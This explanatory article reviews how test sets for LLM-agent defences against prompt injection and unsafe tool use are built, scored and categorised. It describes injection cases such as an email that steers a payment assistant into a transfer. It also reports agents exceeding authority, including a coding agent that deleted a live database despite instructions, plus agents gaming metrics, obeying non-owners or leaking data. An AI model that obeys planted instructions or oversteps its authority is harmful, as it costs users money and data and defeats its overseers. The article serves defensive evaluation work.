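# Independently sourced and author-built attack sets for testing LLM agents against prompt injection and unsafe tool use

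## How agents are attacked and how their defences are tested

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to software tools, so it can send emails, change files or move money as well as produce text. Agents work on material that strangers can write to, such as inboxes, web pages and shared documents, and an attacker who plants the right text there can sometimes make the agent use its tools to harm its user. Developers have built many defences against this, and they support them by reporting how many attacks they ran and how many were stopped. The team that built the defence often writes these attacks, but sometimes they come from an outside group that has never seen the defence. Results from the two kinds of test may not mean the same thing.

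### How an agent reads and acts

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop of six steps. The agent receives a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and a request from the user. It may fetch background material from a database, and it may reason about what to do next. It then generates a tool call, which contains a tool's name and the parameters to run it with. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model, which starts the loop again.

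*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model uses tools without executing anything itself. A host program shows the model a list of tool definitions, the model emits a structured call, and the host runs it. The paper defines a tool invocation broadly, as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or otherwise act on information. By this definition, opening an inbox and making a bank transfer are both tool calls.

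The model processes all the text that passes through the loop as a single sequence in one context, even though developers regard the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and the tool results as untrusted, and put markers between them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It likens the flaw to SQL injection, a web attack in which a database runs a stranger's input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, thinks this comparison makes the problem look easier to fix than it is. A programmer can make a database keep commands and data apart, but a language model just predicts the next token from the text so far, and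 he doubts that anyone will fully fix prompt injection the way programmers can fix SQL injection. He advises relying mainly on ordinary, non-LLM code to limit what the system can do.

One common defence that partly follows that advice is a gate, a check between the model and its tools that decides whether each call may go ahead. The gate may be a fixed rule or a second model. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, places a trained guard model just before the tool runs. Other defences work earlier, by filtering incoming text or by training the model to disregard instructions that appear in the wrong place.

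### Injection, and harm without injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that the model follows over the developer's. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the system will read. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview, and the model follows it. NIST notes that the victim of an indirect injection is often the user.

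In indirect injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that an agent will read while doing a task for its user. For example, an attacker might email a woman whose assistant can read her mail and send money from her account. The email tells the assistant to make a transfer. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the email and makes the transfer.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. For example, a builder emails a user an invoice for £450 and, a week later, a corrected one for £400 that replaces it. She asks her assistant to pay what she owes the builder, and it pays both invoices. The emails are genuine and the assistant has valid access to her account, but it has paid £450 that she did not owe. This is unsafe tool use, meaning a tool call that does harm or goes beyond what the user authorised, whatever the cause. Surapani and colleagues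 point out that a valid credential establishes who is making a request, but not whether that person's authority extends to the particular action.

Injection is therefore one of several causes of unsafe tool use. The security foundation OWASP lists "tool misuse" among the main risks of agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, it attributes this misuse to ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. Only poisoned inputs require an attacker. Users can also cause unsafe tool use by openly asking for something harmful. AgentHarm, a benchmark that *StepGuard* uses, consists of such requests, with tasks in fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and tests whether the agent refuses them or carries them out.

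This matters for testing because defences check for different things. A filter that looks for planted instructions would find none in the builder's invoices. A gate that compares each payment with what the owner owes might stop the second transfer, even though it does not check for injection. An attack set containing only injections cannot show whether a defence would work in the builder's case.

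### The parts of a security test

A security test of an agent has several layers, and different people can make each one. The top layer is the attack taxonomy, a set of categories with rules for assigning attacks to them. An attack class is one of the taxonomy's top-level categories. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2024) sorts attacks mainly by where they enter the agent, which may be the user's prompt, the tool results, the memory or the system prompt. NIST sorts them first by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt the service, corrupt its behaviour, extract private information or get round restrictions on use. The malicious email described above would fall into a different class under each scheme, and both classifications would be valid.

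Each class contains cases, which are the concrete attempts that a tester runs. For example, the class "tool results" includes the case of an email in a particular inbox that asks for a particular transfer while the user wants a summary. The cases together make up the attack set, and they need a simulated environment to run in. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides mock inboxes, calendars and bank accounts filled with harmless dummy data, with marked places where an attack can be inserted. Each of its cases pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. The defence under test is placed inside or around the agent.

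The last layer is the scorer, which decides whether the attack worked. AgentDojo uses short deterministic programs that inspect the environment after the run to check, for example, whether an email was sent or money was transferred. ToolEmu, an earlier test bed, uses a language model both to simulate the tools and to judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues object that an injection that can hijack the agent may also hijack the judge. Agent Security Bench combines the two approaches. It counts an attack as successful when the agent uses the attacker's tools, but it uses a language model to decide whether the agent refused.

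### Four rates, worked once

Suppose a team puts a gate in front of the payment assistant. The team runs 200 attack cases, each leading to at most one harmful action, and then 100 ordinary tasks with no attack. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Count |
|---|---|
| Attack cases run | 200 |
| Cases in which the model did not take the bait | 120 |
| Harmful actions that reached the gate | 80 |
| Harmful actions that the gate stopped | 72 |
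| Harmful actions that the gate let through | 8 |
| Attack cases in which the attacker got what he wanted | 6 |
| Ordinary tasks run | 100 |
| Legitimate tool calls in those tasks | 250 |
| Legitimate tool calls that the gate blocked | 10 |
| Ordinary tasks completed with the gate on | 82 |
| Ordinary tasks completed with the gate off | 90 |

Four measures come out of this table.

- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack cases in which the attacker reaches his goal: 6 out of 200, or 3%.
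- The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate fails to stop: 8 out of 80, or 10%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that the gate blocks: 10 out of 250, or 4%.
- Task utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes: 82%, against 90% without the gate.

The 3% ASR and the 10% miss rate come from the same trial. They differ mostly because the model ignored 120 of the attacks before they reached the gate, and slightly because two of the eight transfers that got through went to a mistyped account and failed. If the same gate were placed behind a model that fell for all 200 attacks, a 10% miss rate would let 20 harmful actions through. If three in four of those again succeeded, the ASR would rise to 7.5% with no change to the gate. To separate these effects, *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) records the traffic between agent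 and model and counts refusals by the model separately from interceptions by the agent's own defences. Only attacks that get past both count towards the ASR.

Published figures also use these names for different things. Agent Security Bench's false-negative and false-positive rates count pieces of data that a detector wrongly passes or wrongly flags, whereas the table above counts actions. If a detector misses a poisoned email that the model then ignores, the miss is a false negative in Agent Security Bench but isn't counted in the table.

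*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most published evaluations omit the false-positive rate, and remarks that a defence which stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behaviour is impractical. A low ASR can also result from a model being too weak to carry out the attacker's task. Of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average ASR, 19.01%, but it also completed none of the ordinary tasks when it was not under attack. To account for this, they multiply the completion rate without attack by one minus the ASR, which gives Mixtral a score of zero.

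Utility is also measured while an attack is in progress. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the agent does the user's task and the attack leaves no side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, describes the figure simply as success at the user's task under injection and notes that it can overlap with the ASR. For example, an agent may pay the bill and also send money to the attacker.

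### Three test beds from 2024

Studies in this literature repeatedly use three public test beds, all from 2024. AgentDojo was released in June 2024 with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases across four environments: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The 629 cases pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, and there are only 27 attacker goals in total.

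InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, contains 1,054 cases of indirect injection. It is simpler because it gives the model a single tampered-with tool result and does not test planning. A direct-harm attack succeeds when the agent calls the attacker's tool. A data-stealing attack succeeds only when the agent both obtains the private information and passes it on.

Agent Security Bench covers the widest range of attack types of the three, with ten scenarios, 400 attack tasks and 13 attack methods. Average attack success rates range from 7.92% for poisoning the agent's memory to 84.30% for attacks that combine several routes.

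Those percentages come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation and don't indicate how current models would perform, but researchers still use the environments. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo's four suites. *RAISED* (2026), a training method for resisting injection, reports results on InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. *AutoDojo* (2026) builds a benchmark on top of AgentDojo and AgentDyn and uses it to compare ten defences. Agent Security Bench appears less often in these evaluations, though *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), on attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, cites it along with InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

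Evaluations on AgentDojo do not always use the same test. The version in *SecOPD* has 949 cases, and since the counts for Slack, travel and banking have not changed since 2024, all the growth is in the workspace suite. *Heads of Security* (2026) omits two of the workspace user tasks for one model and five for another. The choice of attack matters more than these differences in test cases. AgentDojo supplies the tasks and the attacker's goals, but the tester decides how to word the injection. *SecOPD* uses the benchmark's built-in attack, which is static, meaning that nobody revises it in response to the defence. Its 949 cases therefore vary the user's task and the attacker's goal but use the same template to word the injection.

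### What a block rate depends on

Test results for jailbreak filters, which screen prompts to a chatbot rather than an agent's actions, can depend heavily on the choice of attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards against different classes of attack, using the same 100 harmful behaviours for each class. One filter stopped every prompt that carried a universal suffix, a fixed string that an attacker can append to any request. At the same setting, it stopped none of the 100 fluent prompts that a search program had tuned individually.

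Suppose an attack set mixes several classes, with a share *w* of its cases in each, and a defence blocks a fraction *b* of the cases in each. The block rate for the whole set is then

*B* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ

For this filter, *b*₁ = 1 for the suffix and *b*₂ = 0 for the fluent prompts, so *B* = *w*₁. The same filter blocks 99% of a set with 99 suffix attacks and one fluent prompt, but 1% of a set with the proportions reversed. Whoever assembles the set chooses each *w*, and leaving out a class sets its *w* to zero.

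Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 papers they collected on injection attacks generate their attacks by automated search, while defences and benchmarks still test mainly against hand-written templates. They warn of a "false sense of security". Templates are easy to write and widely known, and a team that has just built a gate will naturally write the attacks it had in mind when building it, even when acting in good faith. A 99% block rate on those attacks could therefore mean that the gate is excellent, or that the set contains little except what the gate was made to stop.

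## What it means for an attack set to be independent of the defence

An attack set is independent of a defence if it would have been the same had the defence been different. For example, if a team's defence lets a payment assistant send money only to payees on an approved list, the team will probably write attacks that ask for transfers to unlisted payees. A team that had built a spending limit would write more attacks that ask for large transfers. The assistant and its likely attackers are the same in both cases, so the difference in the attacks comes from the defences.

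The attacks can also shape the defence. Developers who see the attacks while building a defence may end up fitting it to them, even if someone else wrote the attacks. A block rate is easiest to interpret when neither the attacks nor the defence shaped the other.

### Six questions to ask about a test

A test involves several separate choices, and the defence can affect most of them.

1. Who made the categories? Whoever draws them up decides which kinds of harm count as attacks at all.
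2. Who wrote the cases? Two people who start from the category "unauthorised payment" may write very different emails.
3. Who chose which cases to run? A public benchmark may contain hundreds, and testers often run only some of them.
4. Who labelled the right answers? Someone has to decide which actions the user had authorised, and whether each attack worked.
5. Do the cases predate or follow the freeze, the point after which the developers stop changing the defence? Developers can tune a defence to cases that they see before the freeze.
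6. What did the writers of the cases know about the defence?

A phrase such as "evaluated on public benchmarks" answers at most the first two questions, and the choice of cases to run can change a result considerably. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) test a gate that compares each tool call, including details such as the recipient of a payment, with what the user asked for. To cover memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the notes that an agent keeps between tasks, they first ran 400 such cases from Agent Security Bench. Fewer than 5% of the attacks succeeded, which left little room to show that one defence was better than another. For the main evaluation they switched to an 800-case mix that also includes injections through tool results. On this mix, 40.2% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running the model Qwen3-max, and 4.2% succeeded with ToolFence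 in place. Their reason for switching is sound, and they disclose the change. But they chose the final set after seeing the results on the first, and it contains more attacks that succeed unless a defence stops them.

How outcomes are labelled matters just as much. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that derives access rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. GPT-5.4 reviews the full record of each run and decides whether the attacker's goal was reached, even for AgentDojo cases, where it replaces the benchmark's own checking programs. GPT-5.4 is also one of the five models that drive the agents under test, so in those runs it judges its own actions.

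A tester can at least fix the expected outcomes in advance. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, wrote 17 attack probes and recorded the outcome he expected from each one against each of four simulated systems. Before the first run, he published the file with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the contents. Three of his expectations were wrong. He had expected some attempts to extract confidential data to succeed against a system that had only usage limits, but the rate limit cut off the sequence of requests before the leak. Because he had already published the file, the three mismatches stay in his results and lower the recall (the share of expected successes that the test recorded) to 0.75. Publishing the file first stops an author from changing the probes after seeing results, but he could still have written them with the defences in mind.

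### Own or outside categories, own or outside cases

The answers to the first two questions can combine in four ways, each with an example from 2026. An experiment by Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, used the author's own categories and cases.

| | Defence's author wrote the cases | Cases come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Defence's author made the categories | Metere: four kinds of fault, planted by the author's own program | Zhao and colleagues: six public benchmarks, sorted by their own threat model |
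| Categories come from outside | Maiorano: five OWASP categories, 17 probes of his own | Li and colleagues: four public benchmarks, some of them in part |

Metere studies skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to extend what it can do. His defence compares a log of approved and executed actions with the actual changes to a set of files, and counts any mismatch as a fault. He defines four faults: a change that nobody approved, a log entry with no matching change, an approved action that silently failed, and an action that hit the wrong target. A program then planted these faults in four-fifths of 27,000 simulated runs and left the rest clean. The check caught every fault and raised no false alarms.

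Metere had already sketched a proof that a log which passes the check cannot contain any of the four faults. The experiment therefore confirms that the code does what the proof describes, but it could not have revealed a fifth kind of fault. It included no cases of one that Metere himself names, in which an agent with permission to change a file writes something malicious into it. The check passes in such a case because the operation and the target both match the log.

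Taking attack categories from an outside source does not make an attack set independent if the author still writes the cases. Maiorano uses five of the ten risks on OWASP's list for LLM applications. He leaves out others, such as poisoned training data and compromised suppliers, because his simulated systems have no layer at which a defence could stop them. That is reasonable, but it means the outside list no longer determines what the test covers. He also wrote both the jailbreak probes and the filter meant to stop them. The filter looks for eight text patterns typical of well-known jailbreaks, and several of the probes use those same jailbreaks. It removed all 12 jailbreak findings that the undefended system had produced. To check how far this depended on wording, Maiorano also tested probes paraphrased by a language model, and the filter blocked fewer of them.

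Zhao and colleagues do the opposite: they test their defence, ClawGuard, on attacks written by people who had no part in it, but sort those attacks into their own categories. Their threat model has three channels through which an attack can arrive: web pages and local files, tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard for linking agents to outside tools), and skill files. It also has five attacker goals, such as data theft and redirected payments. They assign each of six public benchmarks to a channel and to one or more goals. This sorting shows a difference between channels that a single average would hide. Without any defence, the five agents resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks in each benchmark of web and file content. On the skill-file benchmark they resisted only 56.67% on average, which ClawGuard raised to 86.67%. Because the categories are their own,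 the tests leave out attacks that arrive outside the three channels, such as attacks by the user.

They also set out to test ClawGuard on malicious or suspicious skills from public repositories. Nobody wrote these skills as test cases, so they are more independent of the defence than any benchmark. But the repositories do not label which skills are suspicious, so whoever labels them decides what the test contains.

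Li and colleagues take both their attack categories and their cases from outside benchmarks, each standing for one type of attack. Their worst result shows the benefit. On AgentDojo no attack succeeded against ToolFence, but on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, 29.4% succeeded with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama3.3-70B. An automated attacker had refined each AgentLAB attack against a different model, and the text was then kept unchanged. ToolFence still had the lowest ASR of the defences compared, but Li and colleagues report long attacks as its main weakness. A set built around ToolFence's central idea, checking the arguments of each call, might not have exposed that weakness.

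Even this study adds categories of its own. Li and colleagues divide AgentDojo's 629 cases into 524 where the attack needs a tool that the user's task does not, 85 where it only changes the details of a call that the task already requires, and 20 that fit neither description, which they set aside. ToolFence is designed largely to stop attacks of the second kind. The split is easy to justify because it follows mechanically from the tool calls in the benchmark's reference solutions, so anyone can reproduce it.

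Another of their experiments is closer to Metere's. To measure what each part of ToolFence contributes, they collected proposed actions from agents under attack and then added two kinds of violation themselves: using a permission at the wrong stage of a task, and using it again after its allowance had run out. ToolFence has a separate check for each. Of the 285 unauthorised actions in the final set, those two checks stopped 113 each, while the checks on the tool and on the source of the data stopped 54 between them. These proportions depend heavily on how many violations of each kind the researchers added, so they do not indicate how useful each check would be against real attackers.

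### Where outside attacks come from

Of the independent sources, public benchmarks supply the most material, including ordinary tasks that can be as valuable as the attacks. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway that runs on a separate machine and checks who is requesting an action and whether that person is allowed to take it. On 20 pairings of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking suite, two current models had an ASR of zero without any defence, so the gateway could not improve on it. But the gateway lowered the completion rate on tasks without an attack from 100% to 80%. It allowed payments only to known payees, and one of AgentDojo's tasks is a legitimate first payment to a new payee. An author who had built a list of approved payees might well not have thought to write that task.

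The zero also suggests that public benchmarks lose value as they age. Their names can mislead too, because studies that name the same benchmark may run different numbers of scenarios from it. Zhao and colleagues ran 438 scenarios from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, and 194 from AgentDojo. Li and colleagues ran 150 from MCPTox and 609 from AgentDojo.

Incident archives supply failures that really happened. Kodathala's main source is the *Agents of Chaos* corpus by Shapira and colleagues, in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live environment with email, chat and file access. It documents 11 cases, including agents that obeyed people who did not own them or disclosed private data. Kodathala adapted eight attack scenarios from it and ran them on 15 models, counting a scenario as a failure if the model attempted the harmful call in any of five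 runs. The 14 models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway in place, no harmful call from any model reached a tool.

An archive describes what went wrong but doesn't specify a full test, so Kodathala had to decide which tools the model could use, what role the caller had and what the policy allowed. In all eight scenarios the caller was not the owner, and the policy reserved the necessary tools for owners. Kodathala concedes that it is "immediate" that such a policy blocks such a call, and argues that the result is valuable because it is identical for every model. The corpus therefore provides good evidence that these failures occur, but the 0% result is weak evidence of whether a real organisation would have written the right policy beforehand.

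Deciding which cases are in scope raises a similar problem. Kodathala rules out two of the 11 cases and reports that the gateway's policy blocks all nine of the others. One of the excluded cases is an owner's request that leads to a destructive action the owner had the right to order. Like the payment of both invoices in the builder's example, it involves valid authority and a bad outcome. The exclusion is fair for a tool that checks authority, but the nine-of-nine result covers only the part of the archive that Kodathala chose. The numbers are also small. When Kodathala ran seven cases of missing authority on six models, the models attempted the harmful action only six times in 42 chances, and the gateway blocked all six.

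Public payload collections are lists of attack texts without any agent or task attached. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) uses two of them to test agents that handle emergency calls, selecting 203 of 546 prompt injections from one and 310 of 600 jailbreak prompts from the other. The wording therefore comes from outside the project, but general-purpose jailbreaks do not refer to emergency calls, so the researchers had to add the attacker's goal themselves.

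They also took their legitimate messages from outside sources. With the same model and defence, an agent failed to act on 18% of genuine emergencies when the messages came from call transcripts and on 83% when they came from terse disaster reports. Authors who write all their own emergency messages may write them in one style and miss this difference.

Language models can also write attacks cheaply and in large numbers. In a second experiment, Metere had ten families of models write 9,724 messages, about half of them harmful, aimed at the same four faults as before. His basic system caught 76.3% of the harmful messages with no false positives, and a fuller version with a behavioural monitor caught 80.2% with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Both detection rates are well below the perfect score on the faults that his own program had planted.

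Metere attributes the misses to the models that wrote the attacks. Some refused, some produced malformed output, and some wrote messages that turned out to be harmless. By his count, the system caught every message that contained a real fault. It is right to exclude refusals and malformed output, but excluding the harmless messages is more doubtful. Although outside models wrote the attacks, the labels were Metere's own, and he counts a message as harmless when its operation and target are benign. The defence also compares only the operation and target, so a message that put malicious content into a permitted file could escape the defence and also be left out of the count.

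Public contests such as LLMail-Inject, in which people attack a simulated email assistant, get round some of this by recruiting many human writers.

### Three hard cases

AgentDojo's attacks were written in 2024, so they do not depend on a defence from 2026, but the defence may depend on AgentDojo if its developers have already seen the benchmark. For example, the instructions for one of ToolFence's judge models illustrate authorisation with a request to pay a bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt", and AgentDojo's banking suite contains a task to pay that same bill. The task is legitimate, and the overlap does not suggest that Li and colleagues tuned ToolFence to the attacks, but it does show how easily details of a well-known benchmark can end up in a defence. A benchmark that the developers have seen is still independently sourced, but a low ASR on it is weaker evidence than the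 same ASR on cases that first appear after the freeze.

When colleagues write the attack set after the freeze, the developers can no longer adjust the defence to the cases, but the writers know how the defence works. This can bias the result in either direction. Colleagues who share the team's view of the threat tend to write attacks that the team has already considered, which lowers the ASR, while those who want to break the defence can aim at its weak points, which raises it. Yusuf and colleagues deliberately phrased some of their attacks to evade their own detector, and the only attack that succeeded against their full defence was one that the detector missed. Either way, the result is a poor estimate of how the defence would do against attackers who have never seen it, though a search for weak points is useful for other reasons.

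To work, a freeze also has to cover the settings. Kodathala tested the gateway on AgentDojo with a list of known payees and deliberately left the attacker's account off it. Any sensible list would leave that account off, so this probably made little difference. But a tester who chooses the settings after reading the attacks can make almost any configurable gate look perfect without changing its code.

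The hardest case is an outside set that the testers rewrite to fit their system, since some rewriting is nearly always necessary. The effect of the rewriting depends on which parts of each attack an outsider still determines: the attacker's goal, the wording, and the test for success. Li and colleagues keep all three for AgentLAB because they replay the fixed attacks and use the benchmark's own checking program. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt the AgentDojo attacks in OpenClaw, another agent framework, and state that they preserved the original meaning, but they replaced the test for success with a model's judgement. Kodathala took the kind of failure in each scenario from the archive and supplied most of the rest.

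SentryBench's attacks contain outside text, but the set is author-built for most purposes, because the authors chose the goals, the decisive instructions and the test for success. Each of its attacks on an incoming message joins a real emergency message, a string from a public collection, and an instruction from the authors, such as one to record the emergency as resolved and send nobody. The defence searches the whole text for known patterns, and a single match is enough to refer any consequential action to a human. An attack can therefore get past this check only if neither the borrowed string nor the authors' instruction matches a pattern. Yusuf and colleagues mixed instructions that their detector would catch with instructions that it would miss, and describe the result as a "realistic recall gap", but their choice of mixture determined much of the detector's miss rate.

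## How attack categories are chosen

Attack classes must be defined before anyone can write attacks for them. This means choosing an axis, the property by which a taxonomy sorts attacks. Common axes are the attack's entry point, its mechanism, the attacker's goal, the harm it does and the component it attacks. For example, an email that tells a payment assistant to make a transfer can be classified on all five. It enters through a tool result and works because the model treats a stranger's text as an instruction. The attacker's goal is theft, the harm is a loss of money, and the component attacked is the step at which the model chooses a tool.

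### What an axis shows and hides

If a team tests its defence on 100 prompt-injection emails, all in plain English and all asking for a transfer, the gaps in coverage it notices depend on how it categorises the attacks.

| Axis | What the 100 emails cover | Gaps that the axis reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Tool results | The user's prompt, tool descriptions, the agent's memory |
| Attacker's goal | Theft of money | Theft of data, disruption of the service |
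| How the text is built | Plain instructions | Encoded text, text disguised as a system message |

A team that sorts its attacks by entry point will see if it has none that arrive through memory, and may write some. But it could cover every entry point and still have only plain-English requests for money, because its categories don't show gaps in how attacks are worded or what they ask for. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) uses a different axis, sorting techniques by the layer of defence they get past.

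Some recent schemes record several properties of each attack. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long agent tasks, describes 22 families of attack on six axes: where the attack comes from, what it targets, how it works, how it develops over time, what harm it does and what the attacker can observe. Two of the families spoof a tool's output, but one targets the agent's beliefs and the values it puts into tool calls, while the other targets its plan. A taxonomy based only on how attacks work would merge them. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes each injection by the answers to nine questions instead of assigning it to a single class. The questions include whether the text is split into fragments and whether the attack leaves the user's original task intact.

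Adding axes quickly produces too many combinations to test. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses eight entry surfaces, seven attacker goals and five paths through the system. (An SoK, or systematisation of knowledge, is a paper that organises existing research.) That gives 280 possible combinations (8 × 7 × 5), though the paper's table lists only the goals and paths that commonly go with each surface.

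A taxonomy also needs a rule for attacks that fit more than one class. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) labels each attack only by its dominant mechanism, which prevents overlaps and makes coverage easy to count. However, an encoded message that also impersonates the user then counts towards only one class, so the counts understate what the set contains. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) gives each attack every label that applies, because a single label would hide combinations. A few attacks with many labels can then make every class look covered, even though no case tests any class by itself.

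Coverage also depends on whether it is measured by category or by mechanism. The MLCommons taxonomy has eight categories, which divide into 17 mechanisms. The benchmark's first release includes at least one mechanism from each category but not all 17. It therefore covers 100% of the categories but possibly as few as 8 of the 17 mechanisms, or 47%.

### Lists drawn up by experts

The quickest way to get attack categories from an outside source is to use a published list. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of which AI risks insurers cover, names OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS among the catalogues that security researchers have converged on. The November 2025 version of ATLAS, which the research organisation MITRE maintains, had 16 attack tactics and 84 techniques. OWASP has separate top-ten lists for LLM applications, agents and agent skills.

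The OWASP and ATLAS lists record what their compilers consider important. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares them with the NIST taxonomy and finds that the three have little in common beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capabilities, ATLAS by tactic and technique, and OWASP's entry on prompt injection by how an attack arrives, spreads and is encoded.

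OWASP's list for agents also mixes different kinds of category. "Agent Goal Hijack" describes what an attacker does to the agent, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" describes a channel, and "Cascading Failures" describes a consequence. A malicious message that spreads from agent to agent could fit all three. For this reason, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records of agent failures, adds a decision rule for each entry and allows a record to carry several codes. All 451 records within the list's scope received at least one code. This shows that the list is broad, but the result is unsurprising given how broad some entries are. The rule for "Rogue Agents", for example, covers any agent that behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope.

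Testers who adopt an expert list often drop part of it. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) tests controls for a coding agent on a single machine and gives a reason for each omission. It leaves out memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents because the agent has no long-term memory and no other agents to communicate with. Although users of coding agents do face the risk of having their trust exploited, the paper also leaves out this category because a lone researcher in a laboratory cannot reliably simulate being deceived by the agent.

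*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) studies what an agent's activity looks like from the operating system. Its attack set represents 11 of the 25 categories on two OWASP lists and partly covers three more. A category counts as represented if at least one attack falls under it, which does not mean that every variant is covered. Several of the remaining categories concern things the operating system cannot observe, such as the training pipeline or how a human interprets what the agent reports.

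A coverage figure can change greatly depending on which list is used. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents a guard model that examines one conversation turn at a time, along with a taxonomy that covers eight of the ten items on OWASP's list for LLM applications (80%), six of the ten on its list for agents (60%), and eight of the 17 on a longer OWASP list of agentic threats (47%). The paper offers these figures as a check on the taxonomy's scope, but they are weak evidence of completeness because the taxonomy was built from OWASP's lists and similar frameworks.

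These omissions are mostly reasonable, but they also let the defence influence the choice of categories again. Maiorano, for example, chose his five OWASP risks because he could switch a matching defence on and off for each one.

Expert lists also change when people find them hard to apply. According to Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, the company's first taxonomy put prompt injection and jailbreaks under separate objectives. Five researchers sorting the hardest attacks into these two groups would probably disagree, and forcing detectors to separate them made the labels worse and detection less reliable. Cisco merged the two groups nine months later.

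The same revision adds a class for failures with no attacker, in which an agent exceeds its authority, drifts from its goal or games its success metric. Cisco's example is a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 after being told repeatedly not to change anything. The assistant that paid both of the builder's invoices might also belong in this class, and a taxonomy containing only attacks would cover neither case.

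### Coding the literature

Researchers can also collect and group attacks that others have documented. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks on agents, using publications, security advisories and incident reports. The paper is unrelated to the corpus of the same title by Shapira and colleagues, from which Kodathala took his scenarios.

They screened 186 sources and kept 98. From these they extracted 284 "atomic" attacks, counting two attacks as distinct only if they differ in mechanism, in the surface they target, or in an essential step such as how they enter the system or what activates them. A different wording, victim model or objective does not make a new attack. They then grouped the mechanisms into eight classes and assigned each attack to exactly one, recording its entry point, objective, impact and other properties separately.

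| Class | Attacks | Did a targeted search name the topic? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | Yes |
| Attacks on tools and their interfaces | 70 | Yes |
| Poisoning of memory or retrieved documents | 34 | Yes |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | Yes |
| Backdoors that a trigger activates | 19 | Yes |
| Attacks on computer-use and coding agents | 24 | Yes |
| Agent skills and supply chains | 51 | Yes |
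| Manipulation of goals, tasks and plans | 11 | No |

Truong-Le and colleagues classify each attack by its decisive mechanism so that the classes don't overlap. If an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, they class the attack under tools, because it depends on manipulating the tool's interface. If poisoned memory merely delivers an ordinary injection, they class the attack under prompt injection. They class an attack under memory only if it could not work without the poisoned store.

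This method starts from attacks already described in the literature, but its classes can only be as complete as that literature and the search. Besides one broad query, Truong-Le and colleagues ran six targeted ones on topics such as memory poisoning, multi-agent systems and agent skills. The topics of those searches closely match seven of the eight final classes. The remaining class, manipulation of goals and plans, is the smallest, with 11 attacks from four papers. Such attacks may be rare, or a dedicated search might have found more. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that class sizes reflect what the literature contains, not how common or severe the attacks are.

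Two coders working independently agreed more often on how to classify attacks than on which attacks to count. They produced 280 and 251 records, which together contained 367 distinct attacks. Only 164 of these, fewer than half, appeared in both sets, so the final total of 284 depends on how a later round of adjudication resolved the differences. Both coders assigned a class to 159 of the shared attacks and chose the same one for 78.62% of them (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The classes are therefore fairly easy to apply once people agree on what the attacks are.

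### Modelling the software

Security engineers often derive attack categories from the structure of a program. They diagram how data moves through it, mark the points where untrusted data reaches something privileged, and ask what could go wrong at each one. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this method to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to find faults in the ordinary code around the model, such as the parts that build prompts, run tools and check permissions.

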